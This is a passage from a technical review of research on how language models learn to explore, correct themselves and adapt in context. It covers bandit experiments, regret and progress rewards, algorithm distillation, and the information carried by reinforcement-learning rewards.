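Outcome reward does little to correct this. Suppose two responses each have three stretches and end with a right answer. If the model had to answer after each stretch, its chances of being right would be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in the first response and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 in the second. Outcome reward treats the responses alike, although the middle stretch of the second did not improve the model's chances. Regret, which adds up how far each chance falls short of a perfect player's 1, is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.4 for the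 first response and 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.7 for the second.

Training cannot minimise regret directly because nobody knows the best policy the model could reach. Qu and colleagues instead reward *progress*, the amount by which a stretch raises the chance of success:

progress(z_j) = P(right if the model answers after z_j) − P(right if it answers before z_j),

where z_j is the j-th stretch. A stretch can make progress without containing a right answer, for instance by ruling out a tempting method. Qu and colleagues see this as an advantage over SCoRe, which in their view ties each attempt too closely to its own correctness.

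In the reinforcement-learning version, the training software cuts a response at a random point and samples several endings. Half answer immediately and half continue reasoning, and the software compares them all in one group. If two immediate answers fail and one of two continuations succeeds, the group mean is 0.25 and the successful continuation has an advantage of +0.75. If both immediate answers had been right, the mean would be 0.75 and the same continuation would have an advantage of only +0.25. The model therefore learns to continue reasoning where doing so helps most.

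Qu and colleagues trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters, one on 4,000 mathematics problems and the other on 919 problems from past AIME competitions. Their method raised the first model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 44.9% to 47.1%, and the second's from 54.5% to 55.9%. Outcome reward alone raised them to 46.0% and 55.0%. Qu and colleagues describe their gain as two to three times that from outcome reward, but the difference between the two methods is about one percentage point. The saving in computation was larger, since models trained on outcome reward alone needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. A simple length penalty lowered the second model's accuracy to 50.8%.

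Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, trained models to explore longer and more usefully, using outcome reward without a progress bonus. Their explanation starts with a model that guesses up to k times, is wrong each time with probability p, and can always recognise a right answer. The probability that all k guesses are wrong is p^k. With p = 0.9, a single guess is right 10% of the time, while at least one of ten guesses is right 65% of the time. Extra guesses help little if the model can't check them.

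Training with outcome reward leads a model to make more attempts within a response because of the updates from failed responses. GRPO makes every token of a failed response less probable, including the one that ends it. Some of the ending token's probability moves to tokens that continue the response, such as another "Wait", and the longer response may then earn reward. When Setlur and colleagues removed the updates from failed responses, the number of attempts stopped growing in Countdown, a number puzzle.

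The ability to check was equally important. A model with 3 billion parameters improved steadily on Countdown, where it could check a proposed sum more easily than find one. It rarely checked its work when multiplying long numbers, and after training, letting it write up to 16 times as much text raised its accuracy on that task by at most two points. The same training worked much better after the researchers had fine-tuned the model on solutions that included checks.

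The length limit during training mattered too. A model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens learned to commit early and gained nothing from having 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000 at test time. This resembles Lange and Sprekeler's finding that networks with little time settle on fixed habits. Starting with a limit of 16,000 made training inefficient, so Setlur and colleagues trained on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 and then on harder ones with 16,000. Their model, based on Qwen3-1.7B, improved from 35.5% to 43.8% on the 2025 AIME problems and from 22.2% to 24.7% on another competition, and it continued to improve with up to 32,000 tokens at test time.

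The guessing model describes only retrying, since its guesses are independent, whereas a learner would also use its failures to rule out answers. With 100 possible answers, 50 independent guesses find the right one 39% of the time, and 50 guesses that never repeat a mistake find it 50% of the time. After 100 guesses, the figures are 63% and 100%. The benchmark scores do not show which behaviour the trained model is closer to.

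Ordinary agentic training on code has both of the main ingredients. GRPO penalises failed rollouts, and running a test is usually easier than writing a correct repair. The explanation therefore predicts that episodes will grow longer during training, as they did in several of the coding runs described earlier, even if the agents learn only to retry until a test passes.

### Greedy agents

Unlike a mathematics problem, which contains everything needed to solve it, a bandit requires the player to collect information. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandits described in words, with past choices and rewards listed in the prompt. With ten arms and 50 pulls, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried about 65% of the arms on average, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40%. The models then kept choosing the best arm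 they had tried, which is what "greedy" means in the title.

Ignorance of a better method does not fully explain this behavior. The researchers asked the largest model to use the *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm, which adds a bonus to each arm's average payout and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms with fewer pulls. The model identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. Even then, it picked that arm only 21% of the time and the best of the arms already tried 58% of the time.

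Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on a pool of 512 bandits. Training lowered regret for both models and raised the share of arms the 2-billion-parameter model tried by about 12 percentage points. Adding a reward of 1 each time that model tried a new arm raised the share from 50% to 70% and lowered regret further. The largest improvement came from trying every arm once before handing control to the model, which brought the untrained 27-billion-parameter model close to UCB. The models could evidently use evidence but did not collect enough of it on their own.

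An agent can try every arm once by following a fixed routine. It has to remember which arms it has tried but not what rewards they gave, so a higher share of arms tried is weak evidence of learning. Low regret is better evidence, provided the test is long enough. With 20 arms and 50 pulls, the larger models had lower regret than UCB, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the short test. UCB spends its first 20 pulls trying each arm, which leaves too few for it to benefit from what it learns.

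*When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports a similar problem in trained agents. Some of its models learned to imitate UCB through reinforcement learning. They often had lower regret than UCB, but they could abandon an arm too early, after a few poor payouts. A player that abandons an arm if its first two plays lose would wrongly reject an arm with a payout probability of 0.6 in 16% of runs. The player might still do well on average over a short test, but its regret in those runs would keep growing.

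The choice between imitation and reinforcement learning is less clear for exploration than for self-correction. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 32,000 runs of UCB, and it matched UCB's regret. Imitation could work because UCB prescribes a sensible choice for every history, whereas Kumar and colleagues had no such algorithm to imitate for self-correction. But *When Greedy Wins* found that models trained by reinforcement learning generalized better to new families of bandits than models trained by imitation.

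### Regret as a training signal

In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) have a model play decision tasks and write out its reasoning, then fine-tune it on the runs with low regret. They repeat the procedure with the updated model. The method needs no teacher algorithm, but calculating regret requires knowing the best choice in each training task.

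Selecting by regret instead of reward can filter out luck. If one player pulls the poor arm of the bandit above three times and wins each time, and another pulls the good arm three times and wins twice, selecting by reward favours the first player by 3 to 2. Selecting by regret correctly favours the second player, whose regret is 0, compared with 1.8 for the first.

Park and colleagues applied the method to small transformers that handle only numbers, to open-weight language models and to GPT-4o mini. They report that the improvement carried over to tasks with different lengths, choices, reward rules and descriptions. These tasks are all decision problems with a similar structure, so this is a weaker result than transfer to coding or web search would be.

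The method builds on *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), which introduced a training loss based on regret. That paper found that several pretrained models had low regret but failed in some simple cases. One theoretical follow-up, *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026), analyses how regret-based training works in a very small transformer and connects it to equilibria between several agents. It cites earlier studies in describing exploration and adaptation as still unsolved for current language models without such training.

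*Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) also uses imitation. It calculates the optimal policy for each training task and fine-tunes a language model on the resulting runs, so that the model can act in new tasks. Because each policy is calculated for a task that is already known, it doesn't need to explore, so its runs, unlike UCB's, contain no deliberate exploration.

### Transfer to new kinds of task

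Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested transfer more broadly in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, using a method called PAPRIKA. They built ten groups of text tasks in which the agent has to uncover something hidden. The groups include twenty questions, Wordle, a murder mystery, Battleship and a bandit problem in which the agent must name the best arm after 20 pulls.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated at least 20 varied runs for each task. The researchers took the run that succeeded in the fewest turns and paired it with a randomly chosen worse one. They fine-tuned the model on the good runs and then trained it to prefer the better run of each pair. This method is related to the reinforcement learning discussed so far but simpler, because it learns from stored runs instead of generating new ones as the weights change. It used about 22,500 runs in total, raised the average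 success rate by 47% of its original value, and reduced the number of turns the model needed.

To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues left out one group at a time and trained on the other nine. Success on the bandit rose from 42.25% to 62.25%, although the model had never trained on bandits. The prompt doesn't reveal the best arm, so a model can beat guessing only by using the payouts. This result is therefore better evidence of a general procedure than any of the gains in mathematics.

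The evidence still has weaknesses. The bandit test set contains only one task. The scoring also counts badly formatted answers as failures, so the improvement may come partly from following the format more reliably. Training barely improved performance on Mastermind, even though the training tasks included Wordle, another game of guessing from feedback. ORBIT, which trained across several attempts, did improve performance on Mastermind without training on it, but the two studies' versions of the game and training methods differ too much to attribute this to the repeated attempts alone.

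## Learning algorithms already present after pretraining

A language model can learn from its context before it has had any reinforcement learning. For example, a pretrained model that is shown a few invented words and their plurals can usually form the plural of another invented word. If pretraining also teaches a model to try things and learn from the results, agentic training may contribute little to an agent's ability to adapt.

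### Why predicting text requires learning from it

Each text in a pretraining collection depends on properties of its source, such as the author's dialect or a software project's conventions, that its opening words often don't reveal. Suppose half of all documents use British spelling and half American, and that a document contains ten words such as "colour" whose spelling differs. A model that ignores the earlier text gives each spelling a probability of 0.5, so its loss is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit per word, or 10 bits in total. A model that infers the dialect from the first of these words has a loss of 1 bit on that word and none on the other nine. Pretraining minimises this loss, so it favours the model that infers the dialect.

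In general, the best possible prediction follows Ortega and colleagues' averaging formula, with the possible sources of the text in place of experts.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to explain why models can learn a task from a few solved examples in a prompt. Such prompts differ from ordinary text because their examples have only the task in common. Xie and colleagues analysed artificial text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with an unseen state. They proved that an ideal predictor can still identify the shared task if the examples distinguish it well enough from the alternatives. Small networks trained on this text also learned from examples. The theory explains how a model identifies a task it has met before, which is a weaker form of inner learning.

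In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which features of training data lead transformers to learn from context. They trained transformers on sequences of images and labels, then tested them on new image classes whose labels appeared only in the context. The transformers learned from context if the training data had many rare classes and were bursty, meaning that the same class appeared several times close together. Otherwise they tended to store the labels in their weights. A single network could do both when the data had a few common classes alongside many rare ones.

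Natural text and code both have this mixture. A function name may occur forty times in one file and nowhere else. The weights cannot store what that function does, so a model that predicts the file well has to infer it from the surrounding code.

Training on prediction alone can produce a fairly strong learner. Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict image labels. With its weights fixed, it learned new tasks from 99 examples faster than networks updated by gradient descent after each example. Architecture also mattered, since a recurrent network reached only 25% accuracy on scrambled digits, compared with 70% for gradient descent.

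### Learning from the records of learners

Inferring a dialect involves no actions. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, showed that prediction can also produce a network that learns by acting. Their method has three steps:

1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a separate agent on each of many tasks, and the researchers record its whole history, from clumsy first attempts to skilled play.
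2. A transformer learns to predict the agent's next action from a long stretch of this history, including the earlier actions, observations and rewards.
3. The researchers freeze the transformer's weights and let it act in a new task, where its own actions and rewards fill the context.

The recorded agents act better late in their histories than early on. To predict both, the transformer has to represent how an agent's behaviour improves as it sees results. On new tasks, the transformer explored and improved from one episode to the next, and it could need less experience than the algorithm it imitated. A transformer trained only on the records of finished experts did not learn new tasks this way, because those records contain no improvement to imitate. Learning within a task also required a context long enough to span several episodes.

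*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a bandit test of this type of network in which the best arms were the opposite of those in training, so memorised knowledge of the good arms would have hurt performance. The paper argues that the only plausible explanation for success is a learning process inside the network.

However, *In-Context Curiosity* (2025) reports that when transformers learn to make decisions from biased records of runs on many tasks, they pick up accidental correlations and fail on unfamiliar tasks, even simple bandits. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* that researchers built this kind of data specifically to produce exploration. Success with such data does not show that ordinary pretraining has the same effect.

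### Do debugging threads have the same effect?

Pretraining text contains records of people learning. In a typical debugging thread, someone posts an error, tries a suggestion, reports that it failed and eventually finds the cause. Server logs and laboratory notes have a similar structure. Developers can also add transcripts of earlier agents during *mid-training*, a stage of training on selected data between general pretraining and reinforcement learning. A model that predicts such text well must to some extent predict what people try after a particular failure.

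These records differ from Laskin and colleagues' histories in ways that probably weaken the effect. Most published code shows only the finished result, so it is closer to the expert records that did not teach learning. Filtering agent transcripts for success can cause a similar problem if it leaves mostly short, direct solutions. A successful transcript that includes several failed repairs is more useful because its later actions depend on the earlier results.

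People also know things they don't write down. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in file A or file B, and the experienced programmers who wrote the training text open the faulty file first 90% of the time. In that text, the words "I opened file A" make it 90% likely that the bug is in A. An agent without the programmers' knowledge might open A at random. If it then treats its own action as it would treat a programmer's, it will assign a 90% probability to the bug being in A, when the correct probability is still 50%. It may then search A for too long.

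Algorithm distillation largely avoids this problem because the recorded agents had little information about a task beyond their histories. Reinforcement learning on a model's own actions could correct the error, since an agent that relies on its random guesses will fail more often.

Debugging threads could therefore teach a model which test usually follows which error without teaching it to judge how much its own tests have revealed. To test this, one could pretrain two models on the same threads, removing the failed attempts for one of them and adding unrelated text to keep the amount of data equal. If the threads work like learning histories, the model that saw the failures should gain more from experience on new tasks.

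### Evidence from inside transformers

Behaviour alone cannot show how a network learns from its context. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) found a possible mechanism in small transformers that solve regression problems. Each problem gives example inputs x_j with targets y_j = w·x_j, where w is hidden, and the network must predict the target for a new input x.

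Gradient descent would start with a guess of w = 0 and adjust it to reduce the squared error on the examples. After one step of size η, the guess is

w₁ = η Σ_j y_j x_j,

so the prediction for the new input is

w₁·x = η Σ_j y_j (x_j·x).

An attention layer can calculate this sum directly, because it compares the current input with each earlier one and adds up stored values, weighted by how well the inputs match. Here the match is x_j·x and the stored value is y_j. For example, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), targets 2 and −1, and η = 1, the prediction for (1, 1) is 2·1 + (−1)·1 = 1, which is correct because w is (2, −1). The network has in effect taken a learning step without changing its weights.

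Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified, linear form of attention can implement a step of gradient descent. They trained small networks of this type on regression problems and found that the learned solution closely matched their construction. Networks with more layers behaved as if they took several steps, and learned a correction that made the steps more effective than plain gradient descent.

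This is strong evidence that training can produce a learning algorithm in a transformer's weights. It is much weaker evidence about language models, which use a more complicated form of attention, have many other components and train on text. A large model might learn from examples by a different method, or by several at once.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked inside an actual language model, Llama 3 70B, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave it simple reinforcement-learning problems in its prompt and searched its internal activity for a *temporal-difference error*, the quantity that many reinforcement-learning algorithms use to update their estimates:

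δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation, r is the reward that follows, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next situation and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 1, if an agent estimates its current situation at 0.4, receives no immediate reward and reaches a situation it estimates at 0.9, the error is +0.5, which means the earlier estimate was too low.

Demircan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features closely followed the temporal-difference error. This alone would be weak evidence that the model used them, since Mikulik and colleagues found that even untrained networks contain a lot of task information. Demircan and colleagues therefore also altered the features, which disrupted the model's value estimates and behaviour,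 so the model was evidently using them.

The model had not trained on these problems, so the result is the most direct evidence that training on text prediction can produce part of a reinforcement-learning algorithm. But a temporal-difference error only helps an agent learn from results it already has, and doesn't identify which action would be most informative. The result also comes from one model on simple problems, so it doesn't show that the same mechanism operates during a long coding task.

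### Choosing what to find out

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could explore in a bandit problem without training for it. Their main bandit had five arms, one that paid out with probability 0.6 and four that paid out with probability 0.4. The prompt described the game and listed the earlier choices and payouts.

The researchers counted *suffix failures*, runs in which the player never chose the best arm in the second half of the game. A player that has abandoned the best arm gets no further evidence about it, so a longer game is unlikely to help. Total reward is a poorer measure because luck strongly affects it over 100 pulls.

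The greedy algorithm shows how these failures arise. It tries every arm once and then always chooses the one with the highest average payout. If the best arm loses on its first pull and at least one other arm wins, the best arm has an average of 0. The winning arm's average can fall but never reach 0, so the algorithm will never return to the best arm. The probability of this is

0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.35.

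Other sequences of bad luck raise the failure rate further. The table shows suffix failures over 100 pulls for GPT-4 and two algorithms:

| Player | Suffix failures |
|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | 2% |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% |
| GPT-4, with written reasoning | 50% |
| GPT-4, with a summary of results for each arm | 60% |
| GPT-4, with a hint to explore | 70% |
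| GPT-4, with all three and a reminder to reason | 0% |

Each GPT-4 figure comes from only ten runs, so the differences between 50% and 70% mean little. Only the combination of model and prompt in the last row succeeded. Some others avoided suffix failures but chose all arms about equally often, so they never used what they had found.

The summary gave GPT-4 the number of pulls and the average payout for each arm, which is a sufficient statistic for this game, so outside software did part of the learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that models may fail in settings where nobody knows how to write such a summary. But in a longer test with 200 pulls, GPT-4 had suffix failures in about 12% of 40 runs without the summary and 3% with it, or roughly five runs versus one. The summary's contribution is therefore uncertain.

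Smaller models from later generations than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 failed in the same way. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) tested Llama-3.1 8B on a similar bandit for 500 pulls. It had suffix failures in 85–90% of runs when its *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its output, was 1 or lower. At a temperature of 1.5, it had none and chose the best arm 67.5% of the time, compared with 82.4% for UCB. Random variation had supplied evidence that the model did not collect deliberately, and the model could then use much of it. This agrees with Schmied and colleagues' finding that models do far better once something else has made them try every arm.

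Knowledge from pretraining can also discourage exploration. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) compares arms whose names correctly suggest which one is best with arms whose names mislead. The table gives results after nine turns with three arms, with regret scaled so that 0 is best:

| Model | Regret, helpful names | Regret, misleading names | Arms tried, misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.79 | 1.7 |
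| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 0.79 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.27 | 2.9 |

When the arms had helpful names, Qwen's perfect score required no learning, since it tried one arm and stayed with it. Gemini lost some reward by trying nearly every arm, but this protected it when the names were wrong. A coding agent faces the same trade-off when it sees a familiar error message. Expecting the usual cause saves time in most cases, but makes the agent less likely to discover an unfamiliar one.

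### Recent models interpret evidence better than they collect it

In an ordinary bandit task, a low score can come from collecting poor evidence or from using good evidence badly. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that separates the two. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the unusual one. Only this final answer counts.

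At the start, each button has a 0.25 probability of being the unusual one. A red result raises this to 0.375 for the pressed button, and a green result lowers it to about 0.06. Because these probabilities are exact, Guiomar and colleagues could replace a model's final answer with the best answer to the evidence it had collected. The resulting improvement measures the loss from poor inference, and the remaining gap to the ideal player measures the loss from poor sampling.

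The ideal player succeeded 67.8% of the time, while human players and the best language models succeeded about 61% of the time. Extended reasoning reduced the models' inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but their sampling loss by only 3.0. Several models matched or exceeded humans at inference, but every model sampled worse than humans. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5's button presses barely depended on what it had seen.

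The best rule in this game is to keep pressing the available button that currently seems most likely to be the unusual one, so a player can lose by spreading its presses too widely. In the bandit experiments, by contrast, models that abandon the best arm explore too little. In both cases, the next action is poorly suited to getting the information still missing.

*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) found a similar imbalance when agents had to choose what to measure and the measurements were noisy. It divided each model's shortfall into a loss from exploration and a loss from selecting the final option. GPT-6.1 Sol had an exploration loss of 0.93 and a selection loss of 0.16, and Claude Opus 4.7 had losses of 1.02 and 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a smaller exploration loss of 0.70 but a larger selection loss of 0.38, so its total was about the same. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and the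 prompt did not mention measurement error, so they might do better under normal conditions.

Models also sometimes struggle to interpret evidence. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately and found that models could use the data they were given on small problems but did worse as the problems grew. Reasoning models did better in its tests.

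Results in more complex environments are mixed. *OdysseyArena* (2026) sets long tasks in which the agent has to discover how the environment works. The researchers examined 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found limited exploration in 38, often because the agent settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives. In 27 runs, the agent had collected useful information but later did not retrieve it or give it enough weight. These figures cover only failed runs, so they cannot show how often the model explores well.

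*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) reports much better results on nine tasks adapted from experiments with rodents, such as finding a platform in a water maze or learning which lever brings food. The prompt included advice to repeat rewarded actions and test hypotheses, but did not state the goals. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with 68.0% for the best open-weight model and 38.0% for random play. In a maze where the agent must remember which arms it has visited, no open-weight model exceeded 10%, while Opus 4.7 reached 100%.

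The models may have succeeded partly by recognizing the goal or the task, since the displays marked the goal with a symbol in some mazes and the pretraining text may have described the classic experiments. The scores also use the best of three display formats for each task, with a single run per condition. An overall success rate doesn't show how much the rewards helped a model, but the results are good evidence that current models can find an unstated goal by acting.

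The strongest models in these tests had all had further training after pretraining, so their scores cannot show what they learned from text prediction alone. Later training does not always improve exploration, either. In *When Greedy Wins*, models trained on bandits permanently abandoned the best arm more often than the pretrained model did.

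## How much information the reward signal carries

If pretraining already gives a model parts of a learning algorithm, reinforcement learning may only have to connect them or make the model use them more often. One argument is that reinforcement learning could hardly do more, because a single pass or fail after thousands of tokens carries very little information.

### The bits in a pass or fail

One bit is the information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so an unlikely result is more informative than an expected one. If a model passes a task with probability p, the result carries on average

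H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 0.5. At a success rate of 0.01, a pass carries 6.64 bits but happens only once in 100 attempts, and a failure carries 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits.

On a mathematics problem, this average limits how much one episode can teach about which answers work. The training algorithm also receives thousands of tokens of reasoning, but the model wrote them itself, using its existing weights and random numbers. Only the reward is news. A million episodes therefore carry at most:

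| Success rate | Bits per episode | Total for a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 125 kilobytes |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 59 kilobytes |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 10 kilobytes |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 1.4 kilobytes |

A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which is 128,000 times the largest total in the table. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a token of pretraining text supplies about 3 bits for most of training. At that rate, ten trillion tokens supply 30 trillion bits. A million episodes supply at most as much information as about 330,000 tokens, roughly the length of two or three novels.

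### The published argument

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, used this reasoning to predict how many weights reinforcement learning needs to change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix fixed and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to it. In its smallest form, rank 1, LoRA adds about 3 million trainable numbers to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplies at most 320,000 bits, so rank 1 should have enough capacity to store that information.

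As predicted, rank-1 LoRA matched training all the weights on two sets of mathematics problems. In a larger experiment with a Qwen model, both methods produced backtracking, self-checking and exploration within an answer. Few bits were evidently enough to produce these behaviours, at least in a pretrained model.

Ord draws a more pessimistic conclusion for long tasks. An episode of 10,000 tokens supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token, and an agentic episode of a million tokens supplies less than 0.000001. He expects reinforcement learning to produce deep but narrow skills that carry over to untrained areas less than those from pretraining. If he is right, agents may acquire good habits on their training tasks without getting better at learning in unfamiliar ones. But he also warns that his figures are upper limits, that partial credit can raise them, and that a bit about whether a task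 succeeded may be more valuable than a bit about the wording of an online comment.

In a second essay, *How well does RL scale*, Ord estimates that a gain comparable to one generation of GPT models would take about a million times as much reinforcement-learning compute, and links this to the shortage of information. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. A constant shortage would not by itself explain poor scaling, because it would multiply the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor. The shortage would have to worsen during training, as it may when episodes grow longer.

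Lu (2025), in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning*, discusses a version of this argument by Yingru Li, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also compared the bits per sample in the two kinds of training. None of this directly addresses inner learning. The further claim that reinforcement learning cannot install a new learning algorithm needs an estimate of how many bits such an algorithm requires.

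### Few bits, but relevant ones

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, notes that reinforcement learning can produce large gains within ten to a few thousand updates. It argues that this is possible because pretraining supplies many bits, but about the wrong objective. To predict the record of a successful bug fix, a model has to learn the programmer's variable names and comment style as well as the steps that fixed the bug, whereas the reward depends only on whether the fix worked.

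Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They estimate that k attempts at one problem provide k · H(R) bits of useful information, where H(R) is the entropy of the reward R. Features that help an answer succeed repeatedly coincide with reward, so their effects add up over many attempts, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel. A model that imitates one written solution cannot separate the two kinds of feature this way.

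The advantage disappears when the model has to memorise a fact. Suppose it must learn an arbitrary number between 1 and 1,000. One labelled example supplies the whole number, about 10 bits. A learner told only "right" or "wrong" needs about 500 guesses on average, even if it never repeats one. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post, reports that the results of 60 small training runs on a similar memorisation task matched the theory. Reinforcement learning is therefore a poor way to store thousands of project conventions in the weights. An inner learning algorithm doesn't need them stored there, because it learns them during the task.

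### Facts that enter through tool outputs

The limit of one bit per episode does not strictly apply to agents. Command outputs and error messages also carry information, because the model could not fully predict them. If O stands for these outputs, an episode can carry up to

H(O) + H(R | O)

bits about the environment, where the second term is the uncertainty about the reward that remains once the outputs are known. A single long file can make the first term thousands of times larger than the second.

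These facts reach the weights only indirectly. In the library that reads its settings in reverse order, a rollout might contain an output that reveals the reversal, then the agent's note "the order is reversed", then a correct repair. The update does not train the model to predict the output, but it makes the note more probable after such an output. Because the same weights handle every context, it may also make the note slightly more probable in other projects. If all the rollouts in the group had received the same score, neither change would occur, whatever the agent had read. The reward determines which trajectories training reinforces, but some of their content comes from the environment.

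### How long is a learning rule?

A simple strategy for a bandit with n arms is to try every arm twice and then stay with the one that has won most often. In the programming language Python, with t for the number of pulls so far and "wins" for a list of each arm's wins, the rule fits on one line:

pull(t % n if t < 2*n else argmax(wins))

A 40-character string is 320 bits at 8 bits per character. In principle, the rewards from 320 episodes at a success rate of 0.5 could carry that much information, as could the rewards from about 4,000 episodes at a success rate of 0.01.

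The estimate is rough because the line relies on existing parts, including a list of wins and a function that finds the largest entry. A pretrained model may have equivalents, such as the prediction-error features that Demircan and colleagues found in Llama. A network without them would need a longer description, but even one 100 times as long would take only 32,000 bits, about 3% of what a million episodes can carry when success and failure are equally likely. A procedure for diagnosing software faults would be longer still, but it could use much more knowledge from pretraining.

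The 2016 experiments show that rewards can carry enough information to teach a network an inner learning algorithm, even without pretraining. Wang and colleagues' network learned one from 20,000 bandits with 100 pulls each, which gave it 2 million payouts and at most 2 million bits. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 runs 25,088 rollouts per training step, so with pass/fail rewards it would receive that many bits after about 80 steps at the earliest. The limited number of bits therefore doesn't by itself rule out a new inner algorithm. However, the bandit network had an easier problem, because it received a payout after every action and even random play tried both arms.

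### Behaviour must occur before it can earn reward

A training run can have room for a useful procedure and still never find it. Suppose an agent must isolate a fault, change one setting at a time and compare the results before it can solve a certain task. If it takes each of these three steps with probability 0.05, independently of the others, it takes all three in

0.05³ = 0.000125

of its rollouts, or one in 8,000. With eight rollouts per group, only about one group in 1,000 contains a success, and all the others have advantages of zero. If each step already raises the chance of success by itself, training can reinforce them one at a time. Otherwise it may have almost nothing to reinforce.

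In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this by rewarding models for producing a film quotation. They first fine-tuned some copies of a model toward the quotation and others away from it. With a pass/fail reward, the copies tuned toward it learned quickly, while the others failed completely. Without this fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B initially produced the quotation in about 3.5% of attempts and learned it after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models also differ in size and training, so these figures do not establish a general threshold.

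Clay and colleagues removed this obstacle with a more detailed reward. They scored each answer by the number of character changes needed to turn it into the quotation, and found that reinforcement learning could then teach a behaviour that the model had almost no chance of producing at first. This reward supplies more information per episode and gives credit for each small step towards the goal. However, its designers had to know the target, and nobody can write down the ideal sequence of experiments for every coding task. A more practical version of the idea is to give partial credit for useful steps, as KAT-Coder does for finding the right file and *ExecCritic* does for writing an informative test.

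Developers also raise the initial probability through mid-training. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* says mid-training is meant to make success frequent enough for reinforcement learning to begin and to bring the model closer to the desired behaviour. According to the post, exploration is largely unsolved, and developers currently either collect human data for nearly every valuable task or give models so many examples of human exploration that they learn to explore in general. If the second approach works, much of the inner learning algorithm would come from mid-training, and reinforcement learning would refine it.

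### How small the change in the weights can be

Morris and colleagues looked for the smallest update that still makes a model better at mathematics. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the main directions of each weight matrix, mixes them in fixed random ways, and trains only a few numbers that set how much of each mixture to add. Many matrices can share the same numbers. With 13 numbers of 16 bits each, the update takes 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

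The table gives results in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on hard mathematics problems. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH500 contains competition problems.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 |

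Training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the average improvement from full training, and training 196 produced 87%. The paper's best-known result is a score of 91% on GSM8K after training on that dataset. The paper reports the untrained model's score as 76% in the text but 88.2% in the results table, so the gain could be 15 points or about 3.

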